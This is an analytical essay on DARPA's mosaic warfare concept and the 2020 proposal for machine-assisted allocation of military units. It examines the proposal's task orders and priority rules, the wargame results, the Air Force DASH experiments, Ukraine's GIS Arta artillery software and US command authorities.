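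*DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) credits the term "mosaic warfare" to Tom Burns, then head of the office, and Dan Patt, his former deputy. Burns compared existing weapons to jigsaw pieces, which each fit one place in one picture, and the weapons of mosaic warfare to tiles, which can go almost anywhere. In one example, a ground robot goes ahead of the main force, spots an enemy tank and sends its position to a launcher in the rear, which fires. Burns said this sounded very doable but wasn't yet possible, partly because the systems couldn't exchange that kind of information.

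Part of the attraction of dividing a force into separate parts is that they can be combined in many ways. Militaries call the sequence of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking it a "kill chain". Five aircraft that each carry their own sensor, decision-maker and weapon, and share nothing, offer five kill chains. If a force instead has five separate sensors, five command posts and five weapons, and any of them can work together, it has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Five weapons can still hit only five targets at once, but the alternative chains help when parts are lost. If one aircraft loses its sensor and another its weapon, only three aircraft can still attack. After the same losses, the divided force would have four sensors and four weapons, so it could still mount four attacks.

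Clark and colleagues would keep most of today's large ships, aircraft and ground formations. A frigate and several unmanned vessels might replace a group of three destroyers, for example, but small craft often can't travel far unless larger ships carry or supply them. They also warn that an enemy might think a complex, unpredictable force is preparing to attack, and strike first.

### Whose phrase is it?

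"Human command and machine control" seems to be the study's phrase, not DARPA's. It doesn't appear in the agency's 2017 announcement, Magnuson's article or *Strategic Technology Office* (Grayson, 2020), a briefing by Burns's successor. DARPA's *About the Strategic Technology Office* describes the office's work on command and control as technology to "empower human decision making". Still, the agency was close to the study. It sponsored the work, two of its officials guided it, and Patt co-wrote it.

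DARPA's own descriptions also left more of the assembling to people than the study does, in which software puts the pieces together and the commander reviews the result. Magnuson wrote of commanders picking weapons from a list and combining them, much as a football coach picks and positions players. Grayson wanted tools that would let operators put a force together when they needed it, instead of having engineers do so years in advance.

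Later publications blur this difference. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that Clark had joined by 2021, included human command and machine control in its summary of DARPA's concept. Clark did the same in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a 2021 conference chapter. But the mission statement and research topics in DARPA's *Broad Agency Announcement Strategic Technology Office (STO) Office-wide* (2022) mention neither mosaic warfare nor human command and machine control, though they include decision aids. The proposal is best described as DARPA-sponsored and attributed to Clark, Patt and Schramm.

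### One cycle, from task to report

In the convoy example, the commander would first choose an overall approach that fits their superiors' intent, such as protecting the merchant ships and using any spare capacity to search the strait. The commander would then enter the tasks into a computer, along with an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The software that receives this information is the machine controller, which the study calls the "machine-enabled control system".

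The commander enters each task as a task order. In the simplified version that Clark and colleagues used in their wargames, an order gave the nature and context of the task, its location, timing and priority, and the risk the commander would accept. The escort order might cover four merchant ships until nightfall, with first priority and little risk to the ships allowed. The search order might have second priority and allow the loss of whichever craft carries it out.

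The machine controller then identifies the units it can reach, keeping their number small enough for one commander to manage. The commander chooses which to release and can hold some back as a reserve. But the controller may already have narrowed the choice by leaving out units that are hard to reach or seem unnecessary.

Next, the controller requests bids for the tasks from the released units. A bid describes how much a unit could contribute, given its distance, speed, equipment and condition. Crewed units bid alongside unmanned ones and can suggest tactics. The study compares this to a ride-hailing app, which assigns a trip to the driver with a suitable car who can arrive soonest.

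*Can AI Make Your Job More Interesting* (Paschkewitz and Patt, 2020) describes a similar system in warehouses, where workers and robots bid for jobs. Paschkewitz was one of the DARPA officials who guided the study. The warehouse workers could bid for jobs they wanted, but soldiers can't expect as much freedom to choose. A crew could still understate its abilities to avoid a dangerous task, so the procedure relies on units to report honestly about themselves.

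The controller combines the bids into one or more courses of action. Each course specifies a force package (the group of units) for every task, and the units' tactics and movements. The controller compares courses by simulating them. A detailed physical simulation might take minutes when a commander has only seconds, so Clark and colleagues suggest using machine learning to predict results from past operations. They acknowledge that data will often be scarce. Developers can train software to recognise faces on huge collections of photographs, but they will have few records of jamming an enemy's air defence radars, and some of those may come from simulated radars.

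Software can also test combinations that a staff would never think of. Some would have a lower estimated chance of success than a standard tactic, but the study argues that they might work better because the enemy would not expect them. The commander then has to guess how much surprise would help or, if the estimate already accounts for it, trust the software's prediction of what the enemy expects. The study therefore recommends that the controller explain its proposals, for example with a map of the planned movements, the parts of each kill chain and the communications the plan requires.

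The commander and staff check the courses against their strategy and their orders from above. If none is suitable, the commander changes the task orders and runs the controller again, perhaps asking for a search of only the northern half of the strait. In the wargames, commanders couldn't rewrite a course themselves, because the designers didn't want them to fall back on familiar tactics. According to the study, the time each new run takes could offset some of the speed the system is meant to provide.

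After the commander selects a course, the staff sends out the orders. Once commanders have more confidence in the controller, it could send the orders itself. Units report when they finish, when they cannot continue, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy force. If they lose contact, they use their own sensors and predictions to work out what the other units are doing.

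### What the controller replaces

Staffs have long drawn up courses of action for a commander to choose from, so the machine controller takes over more of the staff's work than the commander's. But a staff officer can ask whether the commander really wants to risk the boat for a search that will probably fail, while the controller in the study works from the task order as written. The commander may notice the problem in the proposed course if there is time to read it properly.

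An earlier DARPA experiment supports leaving the task order to a person. Paschkewitz and Patt recall a cockpit assistant called Alias, which let a novice fly a helicopter from a tablet. On a real flight to an oil rig, somebody still had to understand what the customer wanted, turn it into mission instructions and plan well ahead. People found these tasks easy, but trying to program them proved futile.

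The same article gives less support to the study's general reason for dividing the work. It argues that researchers understand human thinking too poorly to say what "humans are better at", beyond abstractions such as creativity, empathy or judgment. The study relies on one of these abstractions when it assigns creativity to people and speed to machines. Patt was an author of both works, which came out in the same year. The experience with Alias seems a better argument for the proposal because it identifies a particular job that software could not do at the time, though better software could weaken that argument.

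In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) object to systems in which a person approves a strike only at the end, because by then it is too late. The 2020 proposal partly avoids this problem because the commander sets the tasks and limits before the software starts work, but it still depends on the commander having told the software what matters.

### How much does "first priority" count?

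In the study's wargames, the controller assigned units to tasks "in priority order" through something like an auction. The consequences of that rule are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the drone and the boat have these chances of success:

| | Escort the convoy | Search the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Boat | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If the controller fills the top priority first and takes the best bid, it assigns the drone to the escort, with a 0.8 chance of success. That leaves the boat to search the strait, with a 0.2 chance of success.

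If the controller instead maximises the total, it compares 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 with 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, so it sends the drone to the strait and leaves the boat with the convoy. The search becomes much more likely to succeed, but the chance that the escort fails rises from 20 to 30 per cent.

Which assignment is better depends on how much more the convoy matters. Let a successful search be worth 1 and a successful escort be worth *w*. Sending the drone with the convoy is better when

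0.8*w* + 0.2 > 0.7*w* + 0.7,

which means *w* has to be greater than 5. Maximising the plain total sets *w* at 1, so it ignores the commander's ranking altogether. Working in priority order ignores the size of the difference. If the drone's chance in the escort were only 0.71, it would still get that task, and the force would give up 0.5 on the search to gain 0.01 on the escort. That makes sense only if the convoy matters more than 50 times as much.

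The commander in this example has said only that the convoy comes first. That is true whether *w* is 2 or 200, so whoever wrote the rule chose a value that the commander left open. A limit on risk could help. If the commander requires at least a 0.75 chance of a successful escort, the drone has to stay with the convoy. If 0.7 is enough, it can go to the strait. But the commander has to know that the choice of limit affects where the drone can go.

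With a controller that works in priority order, a commander could also get the second assignment by ranking the search first. The drone has the best bid for the search, so it goes to the strait and the boat takes the escort. But the commander has to tell the software, falsely, that the strait matters more than the merchant ships. The controller will still use that ranking when it runs again after the unknown vessel turns towards the convoy.

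Paschkewitz and Patt write that their research on coordinating people and software raises deep questions about how to build values into a system, and they doubt that an auction is always best. One of their examples is a delivery network that must choose between its regular cargo and urgent protective equipment, which is less profitable to carry but more useful to society.

They recommend mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for allocating resources when information is scattered among many people. In kidney exchange, for example, hospitals find it simpler and more profitable to match their own patients first and send only the remaining cases to a shared clearing house. This produces fewer transplants overall, but well-designed rules can give every hospital more matches than it would get alone. The convoy problem is harder in that sending the drone to the strait makes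 the merchant ships less safe, so someone must still decide whether the search is worth it, whatever the rules.

The commander can make that decision if the controller displays both assignments and their chances. The controller in the wargames offered three courses of action. That would be plenty for two units and two tasks, but there are 16.8 million ways to assign 12 units to 4 tasks, and the commander would see only three that the controller's rules favoured. It would help if at least one of the three came from a different rule.

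### Commanders follow communications

A military normally decides who commands whom and then builds a network to connect them. Clark and colleagues propose "context-centric C3" (command, control and communications), in which commanders would instead command the forces they could communicate with. They argue that the Pentagon's networks have disappointed partly because the Pentagon tried to make them support a fixed command structure everywhere, which may be impossible under attack.

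Units would pass messages from neighbour to neighbour, so each would need a link to only one other unit. If jamming still cut groups of units off from each other, the machine controller would divide the force into cells, each with its own commander and reliable communications among its units. The controllers in different cells would exchange data when they could, and otherwise predict what the other cells were doing.

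Suppose the convoy's commander is aboard a frigate, and jamming cuts the frigate off from the drone in the strait. An officer on a patrol ship nearby can still reach the drone. The controller could put the drone in the patrol ship's cell, where it would have a commander again. If the unknown vessel then turned towards the merchant ships, the convoy's commander could no longer recall the drone. The officer on the patrol ship could, but might not know about the vessel and might care more about the search.

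The study keeps related tasks under one commander to try to prevent this, since separate commanders may set conflicting priorities. That works if one officer can reach all the units. In the example, nobody can reach both the drone and the boat, so the controller has to split the two tasks between commanders or leave a unit without one. Someone would have to decide beforehand which is worse.

Some of the cell commanders would be very junior and have hardly any staff, and according to the study, the controller would do their planning for them. Above them, a joint task force now has separate commanders for its air, land and sea forces. The study proposes replacing these with several interdependent commanders, each with a mixture of forces that depends on the tasks and the available communications.

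This means the controller helps determine who commands what, as well as matching units to tasks. For Pigeau and McCann, the chain of command is a control structure, so a program that redraws it would be exercising control. NATO defines command as authority held by a member of the armed forces, and redrawing the chain transfers that authority from one officer to another. Whether American law allows software to do this is a separate question.

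The Hudson Institute later gave a more exact rule. Command would go to the node, or point in the network, with the highest "degree" (number of direct links) among those with a qualified human operator. Suppose a relay drone has nine links, a frigate five and a patrol ship three. The drone has the most links but nobody qualified aboard, so command goes to the officer on the frigate. If the frigate loses three of its links, command moves to the patrol ship.

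The rule guarantees that a human is in command, which the 2020 study mostly assumed. It also selects the commander by a count of radio links, even though the officers may differ greatly in experience and in what they know about the mission. Requiring the commander to be "qualified" could exclude the worst choices, but it doesn't rank the rest. An enemy who understood the rule could try to move command from one ship to another by jamming selected links.

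### Where the proposal stops

Clark and colleagues say the controller would use "narrow" AI, which does a particular job such as predicting how an operation will turn out. Their proposal does not include "general" AI, which they illustrate with a controller that decides what tasks to do, writes its own task orders and then approves the course of action.

The limit is sensible, but the type of AI is a poor way to define it, because even a very simple program could cross it. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that whenever an unknown vessel comes within five miles of the convoy, the software creates a task to intercept it, picks the highest-scoring course and sends the orders. The program sets and approves its own task, yet no one would call it general AI. Conversely, a highly capable system could stay within the limit if it had to wait for a person to write the task order and select the course.

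Elsewhere, the study more usefully describes autonomy as the way authority or responsibility is divided between people and machines, rather than as a property of the machine. On that view, whether a system falls outside the proposal depends on its authority, not on how sophisticated it is.

The example also combines three powers and does not show what happens when a controller has only one or two of them. Such a controller might draft a new task order when the vessel turns and wait for the commander to approve it. The commander would still make the formal decision, but the idea for the task would have come from the software.

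### Later versions and DARPA's own programme

Clark's 2021 chapter divides the work in nearly the same way as the original study. People identify the tasks, set constraints and priorities, and say which forces are available, while software proposes courses of action. The chapter differs more in what the software should look for, because Clark wants the American side to have an "optionality advantage", meaning more workable courses of action than the enemy has.

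This could favour a course that is less likely to succeed at once but leaves more choices for later. For instance, if the drone searches the near end of the strait, it will find less than at the far end, but it can still get back to the convoy quickly. Neither rule in the numerical example would take this into account. A controller that did would need another value from the commander, specifying how much success to give up now to keep an option open.

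The Hudson Institute also identified a way to mislead a controller that learns without supervision. An enemy could stage feints and probes and let certain courses of action succeed against them that would otherwise fail. The software might then recommend similar courses of action during a real attack, when the enemy would no longer let them succeed.

DARPA was meanwhile developing part of such a system in its Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs programme (ACK). The programme didn't grow out of the study, since DARPA posted its request for proposals in July 2018, according to HigherGov's *Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-webs (ACK)* (2018). DARPA's *ACK* describes a decision aid that helps commanders choose sensors, weapons and support from any of the services. The aid is a marketplace with "consumers" who need something done and "suppliers" who can do it, and DARPA was studying what language they should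 use for bids and offers.

In C4ISRNET's *A weapon system raises its hand if available under DARPA program* (2020), Grayson says that under ACK, an aircraft that can help an Army unit "raises its hand", and the unit doesn't care how the aircraft gets there. A separate DARPA programme would plan the aircraft's route through the airspace. ACK therefore leaves more to the supplier than the study's controller does, because the controller's courses of action include tactics and movements.

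ACK also lets suppliers offer a result without revealing how they will achieve it, which protects secret capabilities but means a commander can't fully examine the plan. Clark and colleagues thought commanders would need explanations to trust a controller, and a supplier with secret capabilities may be unable to provide them.

DARPA also points out that each service has its own authorities and missions, which makes it hard to compare the benefit of helping others with the disruption to a unit's existing work. The convoy example leaves this out, but the Air Force might already want the drone for its own task. A single commander can choose *w*, but an Army officer and an Air Force officer may choose different values, which the marketplace must somehow reconcile.

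In an Air Force demonstration in late summer 2020, an air commander used ACK against incoming cruise missiles. According to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020), the software analysed thousands of options and recommended both the units and a "play", its term for a plan of action. After the commander chose, ACK sent the play to other systems, which used automated messages to scramble fighters and intercept the missiles. The study had expected staffs to send the orders at first and software to take over later, but in this demonstration software already sent them for the narrow job of air defence.

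Another DARPA tool in the same demonstration, STITCHES, wrote the software that let otherwise incompatible systems exchange data. A marketplace needs such software because a unit can't bid if the controller can't read its messages. Breaking Defense reported Grayson's claim that STITCHES could connect a newly chosen set of systems in about 45 minutes. That is very fast compared with years of engineering, but much too slow for a commander who has just seen a vessel turn towards the convoy, so most of the connections would have to exist before the fight.

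## What have wargames and fielded systems shown?

Clark and colleagues tested their proposal in a series of wargames, using a much simpler program in place of the machine controller, which nobody had built yet. Since then, the US Air Force has run experiments with working software, and Ukrainian gunners have used software in combat to match artillery to targets.

### How the 2020 wargames worked

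The three games were set in about 2035. In the first, an American task force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist forces backed by a great power. In the second, the task force confronted a regional power attacking its neighbours, and had to rescue hostages and recover nuclear material. In the third and hardest, it had to weaken a network of radars, aircraft and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya during a larger war across the Indian Ocean.

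Two American teams fought the same enemy separately. The traditional team had the forces the Pentagon already planned to have by then, and it planned its operations much as American staffs do now. The mosaic team had a force of roughly equal total strength that included many small units. Its command cell set the strategy and divided the missions or areas among three planning cells. Each planning cell had a third of the small units and used the stand-in controller.

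The organisers scripted the enemy's actions instead of having someone play the enemy, and judged whether a team's moves should change the script. A computer model then calculated the result of each turn, which covered two to six hours of fighting. The model had no random element, so the organisers could rerun a turn afterwards to see what a different choice would have done.

### Speed, actions, complexity and losses

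The mosaic cells issued their orders sooner than the traditional team, and their planning times varied less. Players described the controller's proposals as "85 percent solutions", so they spent their time adjusting a nearly finished plan while the traditional team built one from scratch. Clark and colleagues accept that the traditional team might also have planned faster with a tool that predicted how well a force package would perform.

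The mosaic team also tended to carry out more actions at once. However, it had more people in total, and its three cells could plan in parallel. If one cell can plan two actions in a turn, three cells can plan six without help from software. Clark and colleagues point out this problem themselves, though they add that a smaller team may be more efficient because fewer people have to agree.

To measure complexity, they counted the ways a force package's sensors, command posts and weapons could combine into kill chains, and took the natural logarithm of that number. A package with five of each can form 125 chains and scores about 4.8, while one with ten of each can form 1,000 and scores about 6.9. In the third game, at least three-quarters of the mosaic packages scored higher than three-quarters of the traditional ones. This is almost inevitable when one side has many small parts and the other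 has a few large ones. The more important claim, that complexity would slow and confuse the enemy's commanders, could not be tested against a scripted enemy.

In the third game both teams set out to attack across the western Indian Ocean at once, and only the mosaic team achieved its objectives. It began with many risky attacks, then concentrated on the main missile sites, and then spread out again to stop the enemy recovering. The traditional team began in a similar way but lost so many of its few expensive units that it had to attack one target after another. The mosaic team lost more platforms, but they cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's losses. This comparison leaves out any people lost and depends on what a cheap unit will really cost in 2035.

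All these results come from games that assumed the mosaic force had solved its problems of supply, communications, autonomous vehicles and machine control. The enemy could jam communications, but the small units could still relay messages through their neighbours, and at least one could reach the commander from time to time. A mosaic force relies on these capabilities more than a traditional one does, so the assumptions probably helped the mosaic team more.

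The results also cannot show how much of the improvement came from machine control, because the teams differed in both their forces and their way of planning. Separating the two effects would have taken two more teams, one with traditional forces and a machine controller, and one with mosaic forces and an ordinary staff. The second would have been especially useful because it would have tested the study's main reason for machine control, which is that an ordinary staff could not manage so many units.

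### How players used the controller

Clark and colleagues wanted to know whether commanders could come to trust the controller. Players quickly accepted the system and most of the plans it proposed, usually with little questioning or analysis. They could change their estimate of the enemy, the priority of tasks, the mix of crewed and unmanned units and the amount of surveillance, then see how the proposals changed. Clark and colleagues think this built trust.

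The game taught players how the controller responded to them. It is harder to say whether the controller's plans deserved their trust, because the stand-in had no simulation for checking a plan and worked from very simple descriptions of each unit. Clark and colleagues say players analysed the plans so little because of these simplifications. A commander who approves a plan because there is nothing in it to examine has shown willingness to use the software, which is weaker than trust.

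Players were more doubtful when a plan combined units in an unfamiliar way. Some asked how such a force package would fight, which the stand-in could not explain. They also wanted to know what each unit contributed. Without that information, a commander might remove a unit that looked unnecessary and break the kill chain.

The controller gave each of the three plans a single merit score to help players compare them. The score combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well the package met the commander's criteria. Teams concentrated on this score when choosing, although Clark and colleagues warn that it was not a true measure of the force's capability.

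Commanders who see only a single score for each plan can miss the tradeoff they are supposed to decide. If the controller averages the two parts, a plan that scores 0.9 for effectiveness and 0.5 for meeting the criteria gets 0.7, and so does one that scores 0.6 and 0.8. The first plan is more likely to beat the enemy but may take risks that the commander wanted to avoid.

The rule against commanders writing their own plans probably also raised the acceptance rate, because another run of the controller might produce nothing better. It also means nobody knows whether the commanders' own plans would have been better than the ones they approved.

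There is some doubt about how much of the controlling a machine did in these games. *Mosaic Warfare: Small and Scalable are Beautiful* (Jensen and Paschkewitz, 2019) describes how the organisers used both human experts and machine planning aids to simulate the controller and assign forces to missions. Paschkewitz managed the study for DARPA, so he was in a position to know how the games were run. If the experts improved the assignments, the results are partly evidence of what a good human staff can do.

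In the third game, the traditional team's returning players assumed that crewed units would use more of their own initiative, as mission command intends. They spent less time on detailed tactics, and the gap in the number of actions narrowed. Their experience from an earlier game may also have helped, but the result suggests that a headquarters can get some of the benefit of a machine controller by leaving more to its subordinates.

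The improvement didn't last. As losses mounted, tactics mattered more, and the team went back to planning them in detail. Its fifth turn took so long that it had no time to plan a sixth.

### Other tests of mosaic warfare

Jensen and Paschkewitz also report two series of games with live opponents. In the first series, students at Marine Corps University had to delay an enemy brigade that outnumbered them five to one. They led a conventional Marine battalion with a few aircraft in six games, then a mosaic force of similar strength, half of it unmanned, in the next six. The mosaic players used unmanned systems to find and isolate important targets, and in every game they broke the enemy formation into smaller pieces. The article gives no matching result for the conventional games, so it is hard to say how much better the mosaic force did.

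The second series was a tournament of 30 one-hour games between companies fighting for a city. Teams of two to five officers had an automated planning tool from DARPA and had to manage jamming and their own radio emissions. The additional unmanned systems and managing emissions tended to overwhelm these small teams. Teams that failed to use the new equipment well fell back on conventional tactics and lost heavily in fights over buildings. Successful teams usually had an electronic warfare or communications specialist.

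The players in the city had planning software and still struggled, which is a warning for the 2020 proposal, since it relies on the controller to make up for junior commanders' lack of staff. Better software might have helped, but the players struggled partly because they were inexperienced with the electromagnetic spectrum, and commanders would still need to understand what a controller was proposing.

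Several teams in the tournament also tried to confuse their opponents with decoys and false signals. They had mixed success, because opponents who misunderstood the signals or reported them wrongly were not deceived. A complex force may likewise have less effect on an enemy who doesn't notice the complexity.

*Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021), a study from the American research institute RAND, isolated the effect of splitting up a force. It used a game in which two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. Suppose there are three battlefields and each side has a total strength of 6. One side has two units of strength 3 and sends them to two battlefields at random. The other has six units of strength 1 and divides them 4, 1 and 1. The side with the small units wins two of the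 three battlefields whenever a large unit meets the group of four, which happens two times out of three.

Grana and colleagues found that this kind of advantage shrinks as forces grow, presumably because a side with many large units can also divide its force finely. The advantage persists at any size if the forces have several capabilities and those capabilities have different effects on different battlefields. Their model contains no commanders, staffs or controllers, so it supports the suspicion that part of the mosaic team's success in 2020 came from having small units, regardless of who or what assigned them.

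DARPA expected people to become the bottleneck. *Distributed Kill Chains*, by O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, reproduces DARPA's four-stage path to mosaic warfare. The path starts with NIFC-CA, a Navy air defence project in which engineers connect existing ships and aircraft by hand. In 2014, the Navy declared the first version of its radar aircraft's part in the project ready for use. Connections made by hand take a long time to build and are hard to change. In the final stage, commanders could assemble new combinations during a campaign, but the remaining difficulty is "scale limited by human decisionmakers".

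### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has produced most of the figures on how software changes planning speed. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments began in Las Vegas in April 2025. The first brought military operators and software developers together for two weeks, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

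In the second experiment, that July, software proposed which platform and weapon to use against a target. Six company teams and one Air Force team watched crews work without software, then wrote tools to help them. Crews with the tools competed against crews without them. In the third experiment, that September, American, Canadian and British operators tested software that drew up whole courses of action, covering routes, fuel, timing and the make-up of the force. In both experiments, people decided which proposals to use.

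| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: time to produce options | About 16 minutes | About 8 seconds |
| DASH 2: number of options | 3 | 10 |
| DASH 3: time to produce options | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH 3: options judged viable | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The figures for DASH 2 come from an interview with Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The figures for DASH 3 come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an article by an Air Force public affairs writer. The Air Force therefore announced the results of tests that it had organised, on software that it had helped to write.

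Some of the comparisons are inexact. One sets the best tool's 97 per cent against typical human performance of 48 per cent. Claude's times imply that the software was 120 times faster than people, but *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes an early estimate of 16 times from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiments. The two officers may have been measuring different things. By either figure, the software produced options much faster.

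The software's options were not always usable. Claude said that many needed a person to check or adjust them, such as one that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, reported that the software was about as accurate as people. It added that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70 per cent to more than 90. Both accounts could be right, since people under pressure also produce many bad options.

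The DASH 3 simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The improvement in DASH 3 therefore doesn't show that developers had fixed the problem with clouds. Ohlund also said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from the AI. That is encouraging, but two weeks is a short time to look for rare errors.

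Producing options quickly is only useful if someone can review them. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 for each problem. If 70 per cent of those 300 were valid, 90 would be invalid, and even at 97 per cent, 9 would be. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours to check all 300.

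In practice nobody would read 300 options, so their order matters a great deal. Collins reports that the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. This ranking serves the same purpose as the merit score in the 2020 games, and it has the same weakness if the commander can't see how the software interpreted that intent.

Operators in DASH 3 seem to have had more freedom than the players in 2020. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some outputs were about 80 per cent solutions and gave her team a starting point to build on. That figure is close to the "85 percent" from the wargames, but Nguyen's team could apparently supply the missing part, whereas a player in 2020 had to hope that the controller would produce it on the next run.

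Not everyone comes to trust such tools. The War Zone describes earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him, a risk that wargame players don't face.

According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary, in one DASH experiment AI let people deal with twice as many operational problems and produced three times as many solutions, with no loss of quality. This is probably a better measure than seconds per option, because it counts work that people completed. It also suggests a smaller benefit, a doubling rather than the factor of 16 or 120 that the raw speeds would suggest. One would expect this if people still have to understand each problem before they decide.

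In 2026 the Air Force combined tools from earlier experiments in a larger one called MASH. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, reports that, according to Ohlund, Air Force battle managers prepare options involving space and cyber operations but have no authority to carry them out. Software can put a satellite and a bomber in the same plan in a few seconds, but more than one organisation must then approve the plan. The DASH speeds do not include the wait for approval. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, also reports faster decisions in MASH but gives no figures.

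The most recent DASH put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a government-owned program, the "orchestrator", that lets competing companies' tools run side by side. This could help fill a gap in the evidence by letting the Air Force give several tools the same problem and compare their answers. The Air Force also collected data on the crew's workload, and its own laboratory's human performance wing analysed some of the data. The Air Force intends to move successful tools onto the classified networks that crews use in operations.

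### Artillery software in Ukraine

Ukraine's GIS Arta has faced a harder test than any of these because it has been used in combat. According to a trade magazine article, *Ukraine Conflict*, developers produced it before the 2022 invasion, drawing on the fighting in the Donbas since 2014. It collects reports from drones, smartphones and rangefinders and passes requests for fire to the nearest available weapons. Like the 2020 proposal, it is often compared to ride-hailing apps.

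Accounts differ on whether a person or Ukraine's artillery software matches weapons to targets. In New America's *How Ukraine's “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia*, a user selects a target on a touchscreen and the software highlights the batteries within range. The software also takes into account which munitions suit the target, so a mortar team might get soldiers in the open and a howitzer battery might get a vehicle. Kim, relying on a report in The Times, writes in *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program... "Thanks for Musk's Support"* that the program itself chooses the weapon once someone has confirmed the target.

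In the first account, the software shortens the list and a person picks from it. In the second, a person approves the target and the software assigns the battery, which is much closer to machine control. Different units may well use the system differently.

New America says that crews can start a fire mission as little as 30 to 45 seconds after finding a target, but it doesn't say who timed this or how often crews achieve it. There is no comparison with similar batteries that lacked the software. The war does show that soldiers will rely on automatic matching when the task is narrow. Here the software checks whether a battery is in range, most requests are of the same kind, and it doesn't have to decide how much of a search to give up to make a convoy slightly safer.

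A newer Ukrainian system, KRIP-A, leaves more of the allocation to command posts. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (2026) describes software that automates the preparation of fire, helps staffs plan fire and reconnaissance tasks, sends the tasks to units and lets commanders follow their progress. The developer claims the system cuts the cost of hitting a target by about 30 per cent and reduces the number of ranging shots several-fold. Fewer ranging shots would result from better calculation and would be little evidence of whether the right battery got the task.

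### American systems in 2026

The US military is also building AI into the systems its headquarters use. Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps staffs identify and manage targets, so it supports choosing targets more than allocating forces. The Army's Next Generation C2 is broader. It is meant to replace many separate systems with shared data and a set of applications for commanders and staffs, while commanders still make the decisions.

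The U.S. Army planned to test Next Generation C2 with a whole division in July 2026, in a mock battle at its National Training Center. The test would include a live opponent and real radios, two of the main things missing from the 2020 wargames. But the Army would be judging its own programme, and a good result for the whole network would not show how well any one application assigned units to tasks.

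In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, one of seven projects in its AI strategy. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision) will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. Agent Network builds on the work of Palantir, whose software also underlies Maven. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own, and that commanders make every decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action, and that "predictive targeting" will be among the first uses.

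In the 2020 proposal, the cycle starts with a commander's task order, whereas agents that scan for developments can suggest a response before anyone has written an order. The department promises rigorous testing, but its announcement contains no test results.

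## Can software reassign forces under existing command authorities?

Software can put an Air Force drone and a Navy boat into the same plan within seconds, but an officer still needs the authority to send each of them. American units on operations normally belong to a combatant command, a large headquarters responsible for a region or for a function such as cyber operations. Within one combatant command, the commander can probably let software move units between officers under rules set in advance. Moving a unit from one combatant command to another requires the Secretary of Defense's authority.

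### Who may direct a unit?

Federal law sets out the powers of combatant commanders in the United States Code's *Combatant Commands* chapter (2024), but most of the narrower authorities come from joint doctrine. Joint Staff J7's *JTF C2 and Organization* (2017) collects their definitions in a guide for joint task forces, temporary headquarters that lead units from several services on one mission.

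| Authority | Who holds it | What it allows | Can the holder delegate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant command (COCOM) | The commander of a combatant command | Organising and employing forces, setting the chain of command, directing logistics and joint training | No, but the commander can delegate OPCON and TACON |
| Operational control (OPCON) | A combatant commander or a subordinate commander | Organising forces, assigning tasks, setting objectives | Yes, to subordinate commanders |
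| Tactical control (TACON) | A combatant commander or a subordinate commander | Directing the movements needed for tasks already assigned | Yes, unless the order forbids it |
| Support | A superior sets it up between two subordinate commanders | Getting help from a force without taking it over | The superior can let subordinates set up support among their own units |
| Administrative control (ADCON) | The service that provides the unit | Administration, training, equipment and supply | Yes, within the service |

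People also use "COCOM" for the headquarters itself, but here it means only the authority.

Operational control (OPCON) and tactical control are both authorities that commanders exercise, despite the word "control" in their names. Joint doctrine describes OPCON as authority to perform "functions of command", which include assigning tasks. If "machine control" meant giving a program OPCON, the program would be performing functions of command. The proposal fits existing law more easily if the program only works out where a unit should go and an officer keeps the authority to send it.

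### Assigned, attached or tasked

The U.S. Army's definition of command and control covers "assigned and attached forces". Assigning a unit places it in an organisation more or less permanently, while attaching it places it there temporarily. A unit can also receive a task that helps another commander while remaining under its own commander.

The Secretary of Defense directs the services to assign units to combatant commands. Under the United States Code, a unit can then move to a different combatant command only by the Secretary's authority and under procedures that the Secretary prescribes and the President approves. The order for a temporary move normally attaches the unit and states which authority its new commander receives.

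Moving forces within a combatant command is much simpler and requires only an order from the combatant commander. Unless the President or the Secretary directs otherwise, the commander may organise forces "as he considers necessary" for the mission and may assign command functions to subordinate commanders.

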